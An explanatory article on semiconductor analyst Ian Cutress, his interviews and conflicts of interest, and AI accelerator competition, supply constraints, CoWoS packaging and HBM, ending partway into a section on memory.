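# Ian Cutress on AI chips, compute supply and US–China export controls

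## Ian Cutress's career and how he reports on chips

Ian Cutress is a semiconductor analyst who runs More Than Moore, an analyst firm and newsletter, and the YouTube channel TechTechPotato. Before that, he spent eleven years writing for AnandTech, a website that published long technical reviews of computer hardware. He covers all kinds of processors, and much of his recent work is about how companies design AI chips, who can manufacture them, and who may buy them now that the United States restricts their sale to China.

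Cutress has a doctorate in computational chemistry from Oxford, dated to 2011 by RAISE Summit, a technology conference that has listed him as a speaker. For his doctorate, he simulated chemical reactions and the behaviour of materials where they meet. He ran the simulations on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once, and programmed them with the first generation of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its GPUs. AI researchers later adopted Nvidia's GPUs and CUDA for much the same reason, so Cutress had used the platform before it became important to AI.

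Cutress came to journalism through overclocking, which means running a processor faster than its maker intended. He competed at it and once ranked second in the world. In *From There to Here, and Beyond*, his farewell to AnandTech's readers, Cutress (2022) compared the sport to drag racing, with eight hours of preparation for a ten-second run. He happened to meet an AnandTech writer at one event, and the site took him on as a freelancer in 2010. He reviewed motherboards for five years before becoming senior CPU editor.

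The job gave him unusual access, and he travelled more than 200,000 miles in 2019 alone. Cutress counted among his proudest moments the evening when he talked AMD, a maker of processors and GPUs, into a better price for a 64-core chip, hours before the company announced it. He was therefore helping to set the price of a product he covered as a reporter. When he left on 18 February 2022, his plans included "continued consulting", which suggests that he already did some.

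AnandTech closed in 2024 after 27 years (*AnandTech Is Officially Shutting Down After 27 Years*). Its last editor-in-chief, Ryan Smith, now writes for More Than Moore, and Reletter's *More Than Moore* page names a third author, Gavin Bonshor. Anyone quoting the newsletter therefore can't assume that Cutress wrote the post. In June 2025, its front page credited posts on the latest Nvidia and Arm results to Smith and Cutress, one on Intel's results to Smith alone, and one on American chip subsidies to Jon Martin.

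### How an AI chip comes to exist

Cutress usually writes for people who already know how a chip gets made. The route has four main stages.

Making a chip starts with design. An AI accelerator is a GPU or other chip built or adapted to run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but don't own factories to make them. Their engineers decide which blocks of circuitry the chip needs and how data will move between them, then describe the blocks in code and run simulations to find errors. Software then helps them turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. In *An Interview with AMD CTO Mark Papermaster*, Cutress said this work takes two or three years, after five to seven years of research with manufacturing partners. For a general-purpose processor, the designers must also choose an instruction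 set, the list of basic commands the processor can carry out. Intel and AMD use x86, the British company Arm licenses its own, and anyone may use RISC-V without a licence fee.

The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry prepares a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses light to print their patterns layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node. Node names such as "7nm" once referred to a measurement but are now only labels.

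An AI accelerator is of little use without memory fast enough to keep up with it. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the accelerator and connect them in one package. This is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS.

Finally, other firms mount the packages on boards with ordinary processors and networking equipment, build the boards into servers, and stack the servers in racks. Most of the racks go to data centres, many of which belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The data centres use the chips for training, which means making an AI model from data, and inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers.

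### Conference papers, company results and long conversations

Cutress draws on three kinds of material. The first is presentations at engineering conferences. Researchers present new transistors and manufacturing methods at IEDM, new circuits at ISSCC, and whole processors at Hot Chips, and they give details that product launches leave out. Even a conference programme can yield a story. In January 2022, in one of his last pieces for AnandTech, Cutress wrote about an Intel chip for mining bitcoin that Intel was to present at ISSCC a month later.

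Quarterly results are the second source. Companies must tell investors what they sold and what they expect to sell, and the newsletter covers these figures for Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Arm and smaller firms. Results calls give some idea of whether anyone is buying a chip that a conference paper may have shown to work.

His interviews set him apart from most analysts. They are long, he publishes many of them nearly whole, and he asks questions meant for engineers. Two from 2021 show how much he can learn this way and where he stops.

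#### Jim Keller, June 2021

Keller is a chip architect who had worked on major processors at AMD, Apple and Tesla and had recently joined Tenstorrent, a start-up that designs AI accelerators. Cutress (2021), in *An AnandTech Interview with Jim Keller*, began by asking about Keller's disputed role in Zen, the processor line that revived AMD. Some people credited Keller with the design, while others thought he had put the right people in place and gone off to work on a related Arm-based processor. Keller said he had run a group that grew from 500 people to 2,400 and had joined in the architectural decisions, but had written none of the circuit code. He accepted only the title of "one of the uncles" of Zen. When Cutress asked about a later "rewrite" of Zen, Keller gave a detail unlikely to appear in a press release. He guessed that between 20% and 80% of the code would have survived, since hardware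 teams fix the structure and reuse whatever still works.

Cutress also pressed Keller on instruction sets, recalling Keller's old remark that most computing uses a couple of dozen commands. Keller replied that just six make up 80% of what a processor core executes, and said that missing instructions reduce performance by 10% or 20%. Cutress kept returning to the subject until Keller stated a preference, saying that RISC-V was the easiest choice for a fast new processor designed from scratch.

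Cutress had also asked Keller what his own "skin in the game" was. Keller did not answer that part, and Cutress did not ask again. But Keller's employer, Tenstorrent, had an interest in the matter, as Cutress showed in the comments under the article when he explained that its chip had a strip of RISC-V cores along one side. Similarly, when Keller divided computers into CPUs, GPUs and AI processors and described Nvidia as caught between the last two, Cutress went straight on to Arm and x86 without raising the fact that Tenstorrent sold AI processors.

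Cutress let other answers pass unchallenged too. When Keller mentioned that X-ray lithography was on its way, Cutress asked when, and Keller said "perhaps 2023/2024" before returning to EUV. In April 2024 the new machine that Cutress toured at an Intel factory was still an EUV machine, though an improved type, and engineers were still calibrating it, according to the video description copied by LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media accounts. When Cutress asked about Intel, which Keller had left abruptly in 2020, he acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might limit the answer. Keller described a 10,000-person organisation but said nothing about his departure. The Ojo-Yoshida Report's *Jim Keller's Journey from CPUs to CEO* later noted that Keller had still said little about it.

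#### Lisa Su, January 2021

The session with Su, AMD's chief executive, was a roundtable for several outlets, and AMD barred them from printing a full transcript. *AMD CEO Lisa Su Talks*, from Tom's Hardware, mentions the same restriction. In *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su*, Cutress (2021) told readers that AnandTech had argued against the rule without success, then printed quotations interspersed with his own commentary.

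Cutress's commentary pointed out a weakness in one of Su's answers that a plain transcript would have left readers to notice for themselves. He had asked how AMD would respond to Arm-based server processors, such as Amazon's, whose makers were promising gains of 30% to 50% a year. Su replied that such chips were built for particular purposes and showed how fast demand for computing was growing. Cutress called the answer "not particularly committal either way" and argued that AMD could not treat Arm servers as a niche because companies were developing them for broad workloads.

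Cutress was gentler about supply. When customers could not find AMD's new products in shops, Su blamed unexpected demand rather than manufacturing trouble, though she acknowledged a shortage of substrates, the boards that chips sit on inside their packages. Cutress reported her forecast that supply would be tight through the first half of 2021, and added his own explanation that a new order from TSMC might take a few months to arrive. The forecast was too optimistic. Su later told *Barron's* that chips would stay scarce until at least the end of the year, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's Lisa Su says chip supplies will remain 'quite tight' until 2022*. An executive's forecast about her own company's supply is weak evidence, and a roundtable leaves reporters little room for follow-up questions.

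A narrow technical question often gets a more revealing answer. In an earlier group session, which AnandTech published as *All Ryzen*, Cutress asked whether ray tracing, a method of rendering light in games, was specific to Sony's upcoming PlayStation or part of AMD's underlying graphics design. Su disclosed that AMD would offer it in several places, then joked that he had got her to say more than she meant to.

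### Ground rules and clients

Companies decide whom an analyst may question, and sometimes about what. In June 2021, TSMC gave AnandTech thirty minutes with two executives and asked that the questions keep to technology and its recent announcements and avoid world politics. Cutress (2021) told readers of the request at the start of *An AnandTech Interview with TSMC*. He still came close to politics when he asked what it meant to have so much capacity in one area, since one new plant in Taiwan would hold more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity worldwide. Kevin Zhang, the senior vice president for business development, spoke of economies of scale and mentioned a factory under construction in Arizona. China came up only in passing, in an exchange about demand for AI chips, and nobody mentioned its claim to Taiwan. Zhang also declined to give a capacity figure for packaging. The interview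 therefore provides little information on geography and volume, two of the matters that most affect the supply of AI chips. It is much more informative about why TSMC was investing in packaging.

Executives have their own aims in these conversations, and Keller was frank about his. He told Cutress that while at Intel, he gave talks outside the company because, once the press had amplified and argued over them, they reached more of Intel's engineers than anything he did internally.

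The larger difficulty is that More Than Moore sells advice to companies that Cutress covers. According to RAISE Summit, the firm's clients include Intel, AMD, IBM, Qualcomm, Tenstorrent and Ayar Labs, a start-up that connects chips with light. RAISE Summit also says the firm has made content for TSMC, Applied Materials, Lattice, Supermicro, Facebook, MediaTek and Baidu, and that Cutress regularly advises several institutional investors on the technical details of new processors and AI chips. The list has no dates, so it doesn't show whether a company was paying him when he wrote a given article, or whether Keller's firm, Tenstorrent, was a client in 2021, when Cutress still worked for AnandTech.

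The list does not include Nvidia, whose AI accelerators compete with those of Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent. His judgements on how Nvidia's rivals are doing therefore need more outside support than his explanations of how a chip works, which readers can check against a conference paper. None of this shows that a client has ever paid him to reach a particular conclusion.

In video descriptions collected by LunarCrush, Cutress marked a 2023 video on a Lattice chip "White Paper Video" and a 2025 video on a start-up's low-power processor "Not a sponsored video". In others, he asks viewers for support through Patreon, a subscription service, or discloses that the channel may earn a commission on Amazon purchases.

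### AI models and AI safety

Cutress writes about AI models only now and then. The main example is "How To Solve LLM Hallucinations", which More Than Moore published on 13 June 2024. It discusses why large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text, sometimes hallucinate, or state false things as fact. The first half of the post, reprinted as SemiWiki's *The Necessary Step to AI Revenue*, traces the problem to two causes: general models hold concepts better than exact facts, and their makers build them to answer even when they don't have the answer. When Cutress asked a small version of Meta's Llama 2 for Lisa Su's birthday, it gave the right year but the day and month of the transistor's discovery. He attributed the error to Su and transistors being close together in the model's internal map of associations.

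The remedy came from Lamini, a start-up. Its engineers attach many small "memory experts" to a model and tune each one to a curated set of facts, at a rate 100 times higher than in ordinary fine-tuning, according to Best of AI's *How To Solve LLM Hallucinations* (2024), a summary of the post. *Getting the Facts Right* explains that they keep training until the model picks the correct answer every time. The day after visiting Lamini's offices, Cutress described the company's own figure, a 95% cut in hallucinations, as "conservative". He was also interested in its hardware, since Lamini preferred AMD's GPUs even though one of its founders had been an architect of CUDA at Nvidia.

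Cutress has made no known statement on AI safety, in the sense of keeping powerful AI systems under human control. He came closest in two questions to Keller. He first asked whether a chip designer thinks about the ethics of how people will use the product. Keller replied that AI's capabilities were far ahead of people's thinking about them, that the benefits had outweighed the harms so far, and that it seemed better for many people to have the technology than for a few. Tenstorrent hoped to sell to that wider group. Cutress next asked about Elon Musk.

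Cutress also asked Keller whether an AI might one day design a chip that no human engineer could understand. Keller thought this would happen soon, because nobody can explain why a trained network holds the particular numbers it does. Cutress objected that those numbers were more data than design. He then went further than Keller and supposed that AI would eventually replace every layer of chip design with "some unintelligible black box", though neither man called this a danger.

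## Nvidia's AI chips and their competitors

Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI accelerators. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres brought in about 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The gross margin was 74.8%, so producing the goods cost Nvidia about a quarter of what customers paid. This margin suggests that Nvidia has few close competitors, since they would normally force it to cut prices, but shortages of memory and packaging also help keep prices up.

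These were Nvidia's first results since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. For the next quarter, which is a week longer than usual, the company forecasts revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71–72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) adds that the shares fell about 13% after the announcement and that American regulators are investigating the company's accounting. Both points need a better source, since the same page misstates the revenue as $1,158 billion in one place.

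Cutress and Ryan Smith subtitled their 28 May 2025 More Than Moore post on Nvidia's results "China Headwind, Networking Tailwind". The subtitle meant that export rules were holding Nvidia back while demand for the equipment that connects its chips was helping it. Nvidia sells more than GPUs, and a competitor has to match its other products too.

### From the GPU to the rack

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also have circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, which is most of the work in running an AI model. When one group of calculations has to wait for data, the chip switches to another. This keeps it busy on many kinds of program, so the same chip can train a model, run it, or simulate chemical reactions, as Cutress did for his doctorate.

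CUDA lets programmers use that hardware without writing all their code from scratch. They have built libraries for it since 2007, and a customer who switches to another chip must replace or retest that code. Analysts disagree about how much this matters. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded a rival chip research firm, argues that the "so-called CUDA moat" was never really about CUDA. He thinks the largest gains come from designing the model, software and chip together. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which designed parts of its model for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, so the model runs poorly on Google's chips. If Patel is right, a perfect copy of CUDA would not be enough to win customers.

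Lamini, the start-up that Cutress visited in 2024, was able to favour AMD's GPUs over Nvidia's because one of its founders was a former architect of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Few customers have a founder with that experience. Nvidia is also buying more of the software used with its chips, and has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the website where many developers share AI models.

The third part is the network. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that share it must constantly exchange partial results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia's NVLink connects GPUs within a rack, and its InfiniBand and Ethernet switches connect the racks. In *NVIDIA Q1 FY 2026 Revenue Jumps 69% Despite China Export Setback*, Blanchard and Newman (2025) also found strong networking growth in the quarter Cutress and Smith were writing about.

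Networking, the "tailwind" Cutress and Smith had identified, kept growing. In the following quarter, processor sales slipped by 0.9% while networking sales nearly doubled from a year earlier, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Sets The Datacenter Growth Bar Very High As Compute Sales Dip*. By early 2026, networking brought in $14.8 billion a quarter, three times as much as a year before, while processor sales had grown by 77%. The Primer Desk, which gives those figures, concludes that the network protects Nvidia better than CUDA does. Cutress and Smith had picked out the part of the business that went on to grow fastest, though this was a fairly safe call because Nvidia's published results already pointed that way.

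Nvidia now sells all these parts together. Its current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs and switches. According to The Decoder's *GTC 2026*, the largest set Nvidia presented at its annual GTC conference in March 2026 had 40 racks and 1,152 GPUs. At 72 to a rack, the GPUs fill only 16 racks, so a customer who orders the whole set also buys 24 racks of other equipment. A company that makes only accelerators can't compete for that part of the order. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, considers Nvidia's chips the best or close to the best in every major category such a system needs, and says no competitor has as complete a range.

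### Why memory limits how fast a model writes

The GPU does have a weakness, and several start-ups have built their designs around it. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each new token, the chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, out of memory. The arithmetic on each number takes very little time, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. For a single user, the highest possible speed is therefore:

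tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If each parameter takes up two bytes, a chip running a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama must read 140 gigabytes (GB) for every token. The remaining calculations only require division, using the memory figures that Intelligibberish's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) gives for Nvidia's Rubin GPU and for the Groq 3 LPU, a chip that Nvidia developed from the work of a start-up called Groq.

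| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM | 0.5 GB on the chip itself |
| Bandwidth | 22,000 GB per second | 150,000 GB per second |
| Chips needed to hold the model | 1 | 280 |
| Highest speed for one user | 157 tokens per second | 1,071 tokens per second |

Groq's design is almost seven times as fast because its memory sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. That kind of memory takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds only a small part of the model, and the token has to pass through 280 chips in turn. Engineers can raise the maximum speed of both designs by splitting each step among several chips that read from memory at the same time, but the chips then lose time exchanging results.

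A GPU makes up much of the difference by serving many people at once. It can read a parameter once and use it for 50 users' tokens, so one Rubin could in principle produce 50 × 157, or about 7,900, tokens per second in total, though each user would still get no more than 157. Groq's approach therefore suits customers who will pay for fast answers, and the GPU suits those who want the most text for their money.

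### Groq and the $20 billion licence

Cutress (2025) had already set out this trade-off in *Ho Ho Ho, Groq+NVIDIA Is A Gift*, written when Nvidia and Groq announced their deal on Christmas Eve 2025. Groq's first chip, which dates from 2019, had no HBM or other external memory. A GPU schedules its calculations as it runs, while Groq's software fixes the whole schedule in advance, including exactly when each piece of data moves. Each instruction on Groq's chip can direct up to 144 operations at once, compared with eight in Google's TPU, which Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, had earlier helped to create. Cutress thought Groq's chip was cheap to make and among the fastest available for a single user.

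The drawback of Groq's chips was their capacity of only 230 megabytes each. Cutress estimated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama would need ten racks and more than 100 kilowatts. His estimate is consistent with the model's size, since at two bytes per parameter it needs 609 chips, or about 61 per rack. Cutress also reported that Groq had 19,000 chips in the Middle East by February 2025, when Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion to the company. Those chips could have held about 31 copies of the model. Groq had promised a second-generation chip for 2025, but Cutress had seen no sign of it on the market.

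The $20 billion price, which Cutress took from CNBC, was almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq earlier in 2025. Nvidia could easily afford it, as its latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, or about $20 billion every four weeks. The deal was unusual, and descriptions of it differ. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) describes a payment for the right to build Groq's technology into Nvidia's products, with Groq carrying on under a new chief executive. Jon Peddie Research calls it an acquisition of assets. On Cutress's account, both descriptions are partly right, since Nvidia took the physical assets and a non-exclusive licence while Groq kept the intellectual property. In principle, Groq can still license its design to Nvidia's competitors. But Cutress said that Ross and almost all the other notable staff were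 leaving for Nvidia, so a competitor would get the design without the people who understood it best.

Nvidia's next move fits his assessment of the chip. In March 2026 it announced the Groq 3 LPU as a companion to its GPUs, to sit in separate racks beside them. The new chip has roughly twice the memory of the first one, but that is still very little. Intelligibberish says a rack holds 128 of the chips, while Jon Peddie Research says 256. The Llama model in the example would therefore need two or three racks instead of ten. Nvidia claims that the pairing produces 35 times as much text per megawatt, far more than the sevenfold gap in bandwidth alone can explain.

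The deal also suggests that GPUs alone were not enough. Nvidia had been selling them for both training and inference, but it paid $20 billion for a design that does only inference.

### Cerebras and Tenstorrent

Cerebras addresses Groq's limited memory capacity with a much larger chip. A factory normally prints many copies of a chip on a wafer and then cuts them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and uses it as one processor about the size of a dinner plate, with spare cores to replace any that come out faulty. The latest version has 44 GB of on-chip memory, so four could store the Llama model that needs 280 of Groq's newest chips. Data also stays on the wafer for most of its route. But customers need special cooling and power supplies, and a very large model still has to be spread across many wafers.

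Tenstorrent, which Jim Keller had joined before Cutress interviewed him in 2021, tries to compete on cost. It divides its chips into a grid of small cores, each with its own memory and a few simple RISC-V processors that direct the flow of data. The chips use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Graphics memory is cheaper and easier to buy but slower, so by the formula above, a single Tenstorrent chip has lower maximum performance than a Rubin.

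Groq and Cerebras both offered very fast answers by using on-chip memory. Nvidia took over most of Groq's staff, while Cerebras went public in 2026 and continues to compete. The listing shows that investors have confidence in the company, but it is weaker evidence about the chip, because investors in 2026 were eager to buy almost anything connected with AI.

Start-ups tend to compete with Nvidia in compute, the part of its business that is growing more slowly. A More Than Moore interview with the head of NeuReality, another chip company, opens with the many new accelerators at a 2025 industry conference. The opening, as reproduced by Reletter, describes the companies behind them as "almost solely focused on the compute engine". Few of them also sell networking products.

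### AMD: more memory, and now racks

AMD's Instinct accelerators are GPUs like Nvidia's and compete with them directly. For several years their main attraction was memory capacity. The MI300X of 2023 carried 192 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB on Nvidia's H100, so the 140 GB Llama model fitted on one MI300X but needed two H100s. Nvidia has since narrowed this gap. AMD's ROCm software is an open alternative to CUDA, but it is newer and has fewer users.

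In the video *Mark Papermaster, AMD CTO / Ian Interviews #47* (29 January 2026), Cutress and Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, talked mostly about racks and hardly discussed software. AMD was then preparing Helios, its first full rack for AI, which connects 72 GPUs with copper cables. It had bought ZT Systems, a server maker, to get the necessary skills. When Cutress asked how much of the design AMD had finished before the purchase, Papermaster said the two companies had designed Helios together while waiting for the deal to close, under agreements that allowed for the deal falling through. He added that competitors who saw the rack had been impressed, and Cutress did not question this.

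Papermaster said AMD's existing products supported training on thousands of machines, whereas Helios would allow for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. AMD had therefore not yet been a full competitor in the largest training projects. Because Papermaster is an AMD executive, his admission about the existing products deserves more weight than his praise for Helios.

Cutress told Papermaster that he had been concentrating on optical links, especially co-packaged optics, which put the optical connection in the same package as the chip. He asked about the big GPU companies' move towards them. Papermaster replied that copper was cheap and worked well for 72 GPUs, but that clusters of thousands would need optical links. He expected the change within about three years, starting with the largest clusters. When Cutress asked whether a product could switch between copper and optics, Papermaster said designers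 could allow for both.

Cutress also asked Papermaster whether, as an engineer, he was worried by predictions that a single chip would draw six to ten kilowatts. AMD was then shipping 750-watt GPUs. Papermaster said that dense racks would all need liquid cooling, and that engineers would find ways around the power limit as they had before.

AMD has since launched its Helios rack systems together with the MI400 series of GPUs, as AMD's *AAI 2026* announced. Its market value was approaching a trillion dollars by the middle of the year, according to The Next Web's *AMD's CTO*. The rise isn't proof that Helios has worked or that AMD's GPUs have caught up, since Papermaster gave another reason for it. He said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, also need many more ordinary CPUs. AMD is a client of Cutress's firm.

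### The hyperscalers' own chips

Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Nvidia's GPUs and also design their own accelerators, called custom silicon, for their data centres. Google's TPU, the oldest of the three, is built around a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. Amazon's Trainium works in a similar way. Microsoft's Maia came later. The companies control the buildings, the networks and much of the software, so they don't have to support every program that a GPU customer might want to run. They also avoid paying Nvidia's margin, so even a slower chip can save them money if they use enough of them to cover the design cost.

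Cutress asked Papermaster about the main risk of such closely fitted chips, which is that a change in algorithms could make them worthless. Papermaster agreed, saying that a custom chip might do a given job 40% faster, but that algorithms keep changing and customers will always need general-purpose processors. AMD sells those processors, though it also offers tailored chips to large customers.

Groq's history suggests that changes in algorithms are a real danger to chip designers, but a narrower one than the question implies. Its engineers finished their first chip in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and it turned out to run language models very quickly. But the change in algorithms made the choice of memory a problem, because models outgrew the chip's 230 megabytes.

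Nvidia's results show how far custom silicon has replaced its GPUs. Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the latest quarter, or 56% of its data-centre revenue. Other customers, such as smaller cloud companies and manufacturers, spent $47.5 billion, which was 195% more than a year earlier. Since the whole data-centre business grew by 110%, sales to hyperscalers must have grown by about 71%. That is very fast, but slower than the growth in sales to other customers, as one would expect if the hyperscalers' own chips were taking some of the work. The hyperscalers' share has lately gone up, since about half of the data-centre business came from other customers in the previous quarter (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*).

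The two kinds of chip are also becoming harder to separate. Amazon has said its next accelerator, Trainium4, will support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's network that other companies' chips can use, so Nvidia could earn money from a rack that contains none of its GPUs.

### Intel after Gaudi

Intel had hoped to compete with Gaudi, an accelerator it gained by buying the Israeli start-up Habana Labs in 2019. Gaudi combined a few large multiplication engines with smaller programmable cores. It also had built-in standard Ethernet connections, so customers didn't need Nvidia's networking equipment. Demand was low, and in October 2024 Intel said it would miss its modest target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for the year. Cutress covered that quarter's results in a post titled "Hallowe'en".

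Intel had planned to follow Gaudi with a GPU called Falcon Shores. In January 2025 it decided to keep that chip for internal testing and develop a successor, Jaguar Shores, which it would sell as part of a whole rack. Two months later, Cutress was a guest on @HPCpodcast. insideHPC's summary of the episode, *Dr. Ian Cutress on the State of Advanced Chips* (2025), still described the GPU market as shared by Nvidia, AMD and Intel, although Intel by then had no new AI GPU for data centres close to release. In October 2025 Intel announced another, Crescent Island, which is meant only for inference and uses cheaper memory than HBM. Samples are due in the second half of 2026.

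In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel agreed to design x86 processors that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink.

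## How factories, packaging and memory limit the supply of AI chips

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for customers, but all depend on TSMC to make their accelerators. A shortage at any stage of manufacture delays the finished product. Packaging was in shortest supply in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 the most advanced wafers and memory had become harder to get.

### Leading-edge wafers

Smaller transistors use less energy per calculation, so accelerator designers want the newest process node they can afford. Smith and Cutress (2025), in *Intel 2025 Q2 Financials*, counted Intel as one of only three leading-edge chip manufacturers left in the world. The others are TSMC and Samsung.

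SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* ranks TSMC's 3nm capacity among the biggest constraints on AI computing, and says hyperscalers would spend even more if they could get the chips. Adding capacity is slow because factories take years to build and need EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Dylan Patel says ASML makes about 70 machines a year and doubts it will exceed 100 by the end of the decade, according to LongPort. He expects the supply of these machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

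Cutress spoke with TSMC's Kevin Zhang at the company's European symposium about what new nodes still offer. He had first interviewed Zhang in 2021. Cutress published the conversation in July 2024, and a full transcript appears as *TSMC Technology Interview* (2025).

Cutress began with Moore's Law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years. He said some chief executives call it dead, while other people have roadmaps to 2036. Zhang said he didn't care, as long as the technology kept improving, and that many people define the law too narrowly, as shrinking in two dimensions. He objected when Cutress called TSMC's progress "very incremental", saying that each major node improves energy efficiency by more than 30%. He agreed with Cutress that the smaller updates between major nodes let customers reuse designs that were expensive to develop.

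Zhang's own figures suggest that new nodes explain only a small part of recent progress. In *Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a conference talk five months earlier, he said the industry had improved energy efficiency more than 80-fold in a little over a decade. Five or six node steps of 30% each multiply to only a four- or fivefold gain. Even if the earlier steps were larger, much of the rest must have come from chip design and packaging, which lends some support to the executives who say they now have to rely on architecture.

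TSMC's next big step was the A16 node, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer to leave more room for signals on the front. Cutress suggested this would add a lot of cost. Zhang agreed that it would cost more but thought the benefits outweighed the extra cost, especially for AI. Zhang expected production to begin in Taiwan in the second half of 2026. Shilov, in *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, quotes Zhang later promising that another node, A14, will reach high-volume production in 2028.

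### CoWoS packaging

In CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC places the compute chip and its HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the interposer on the package's substrate. The short, dense wiring lets the memory deliver data much faster than across an ordinary circuit board.

Nenni's *Q&A With TSMC on Next-Gen Foundry* reproduces Cutress's introduction to the interview, in which he said that TSMC packages the vast majority of the big AI chips and was under increasing pressure to deliver quickly and at scale. Zhang told Cutress that nearly all AI accelerators used TSMC's 5nm or 4nm technology plus CoWoS, and that the surge in demand in 2023 had surprised the company. He said that CoWoS capacity was growing by about 60%, though Cutress did not press him for the number of wafers, and that demand was still rising.

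TSMC then expanded faster than Zhang had indicated. Its head of advanced packaging, He Jun, said in August 2026 that CoWoS capacity had doubled three years running, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS": ABF Substrate Shortage May Be Second Only to Memory* (2026). That is an eightfold increase, compared with about fourfold at 60% a year. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* also finds that the packaging shortage eased in the first half of 2026.

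Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that TSMC was aiming for 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that Nvidia had secured about half of the year's output. Smaller chip companies could therefore still have trouble getting packages made, despite the added capacity.

Cutress also asked whether TSMC's expansion abroad would include packaging. Zhang said the first Arizona factory would start making 4nm chips in 2025, with two more to follow. TSMC was still considering its options for packaging and working with a partner to build capability in the United States. An American wafer factory alone would not have ended customers' dependence on Taiwan, because the chips would still have needed packaging.

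### How much fits in one package

A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle it can print is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, which engineers call the reticle size. A single chip normally can't be bigger than this, so designers who want more computing power have to join several chips in one package.

Zhang told Cutress that the best accelerators of 2024 used interposers about three times the reticle size, with up to eight HBM stacks. He expected interposers 4.5 times the reticle size, with 12 stacks, within two years, and said TSMC's researchers were working on eight times the reticle size. A full-size compute chip covers 858 square millimetres and an HBM stack about 110, so one chip with four stacks needs about 1,298 square millimetres. Dividing each package's area by that figure gives a rough estimate of how many such sets it can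 hold.

| Interposer size | Area (mm²) | Full-size compute chips | HBM stacks | Packages per wafer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × reticle | 2,574 | almost 2 | 8 | 27 |
| 4.5 × reticle | 3,861 | almost 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 × reticle | 6,864 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

The first two HBM figures match Zhang's, but he gave no figure for the largest size. Real packages hold less because chips need gaps between them and each HBM stack has to sit close to a compute chip. The last column is the wafer's area, about 70,700 square millimetres, divided by the package's area, ignoring waste at the wafer's round edge.

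The packages made from one wafer hold a total of 50 to 54 compute chips at all three package sizes. Larger packages therefore make each accelerator more powerful, but TSMC can increase the total computing power it packages only by using more wafers.

By August 2026 TSMC was mass-producing interposers 5.5 times the reticle size, ahead of Zhang's forecast, and it planned to reach 14 times before 2029. Larger packages also need larger substrates. He Jun expects substrates to become the second-worst shortage in advanced packaging, after memory.

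Cutress doubted that 12 stacks would satisfy customers, because he kept hearing that they wanted more. Zhang replied that TSMC could also build a system across a whole wafer, 40 times the reticle size. Cutress then asked what would happen to these multiples when new technology made the reticle smaller. High-NA, ASML's next generation of EUV, prints finer patterns but exposes half the area at a time. Zhang said he hoped TSMC would not have to reduce the reticle size. Cutress, who had recently seen a High-NA machine at Intel, asked about TSMC's position on the technology, but Zhang would not say when TSMC might adopt it.

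Cutress and Zhang also discussed optical links, and Cutress mentioned that he had a new customer in that business. Zhang said that putting the optics inside the package could cut the power of a large network switch by at least 40%. In his February talk, he had attributed that saving to existing optics that plug into the circuit board and given a figure of 50% for optics inside the package.

### High-bandwidth memory

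High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of eight or 12 layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base chip. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the layers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM.

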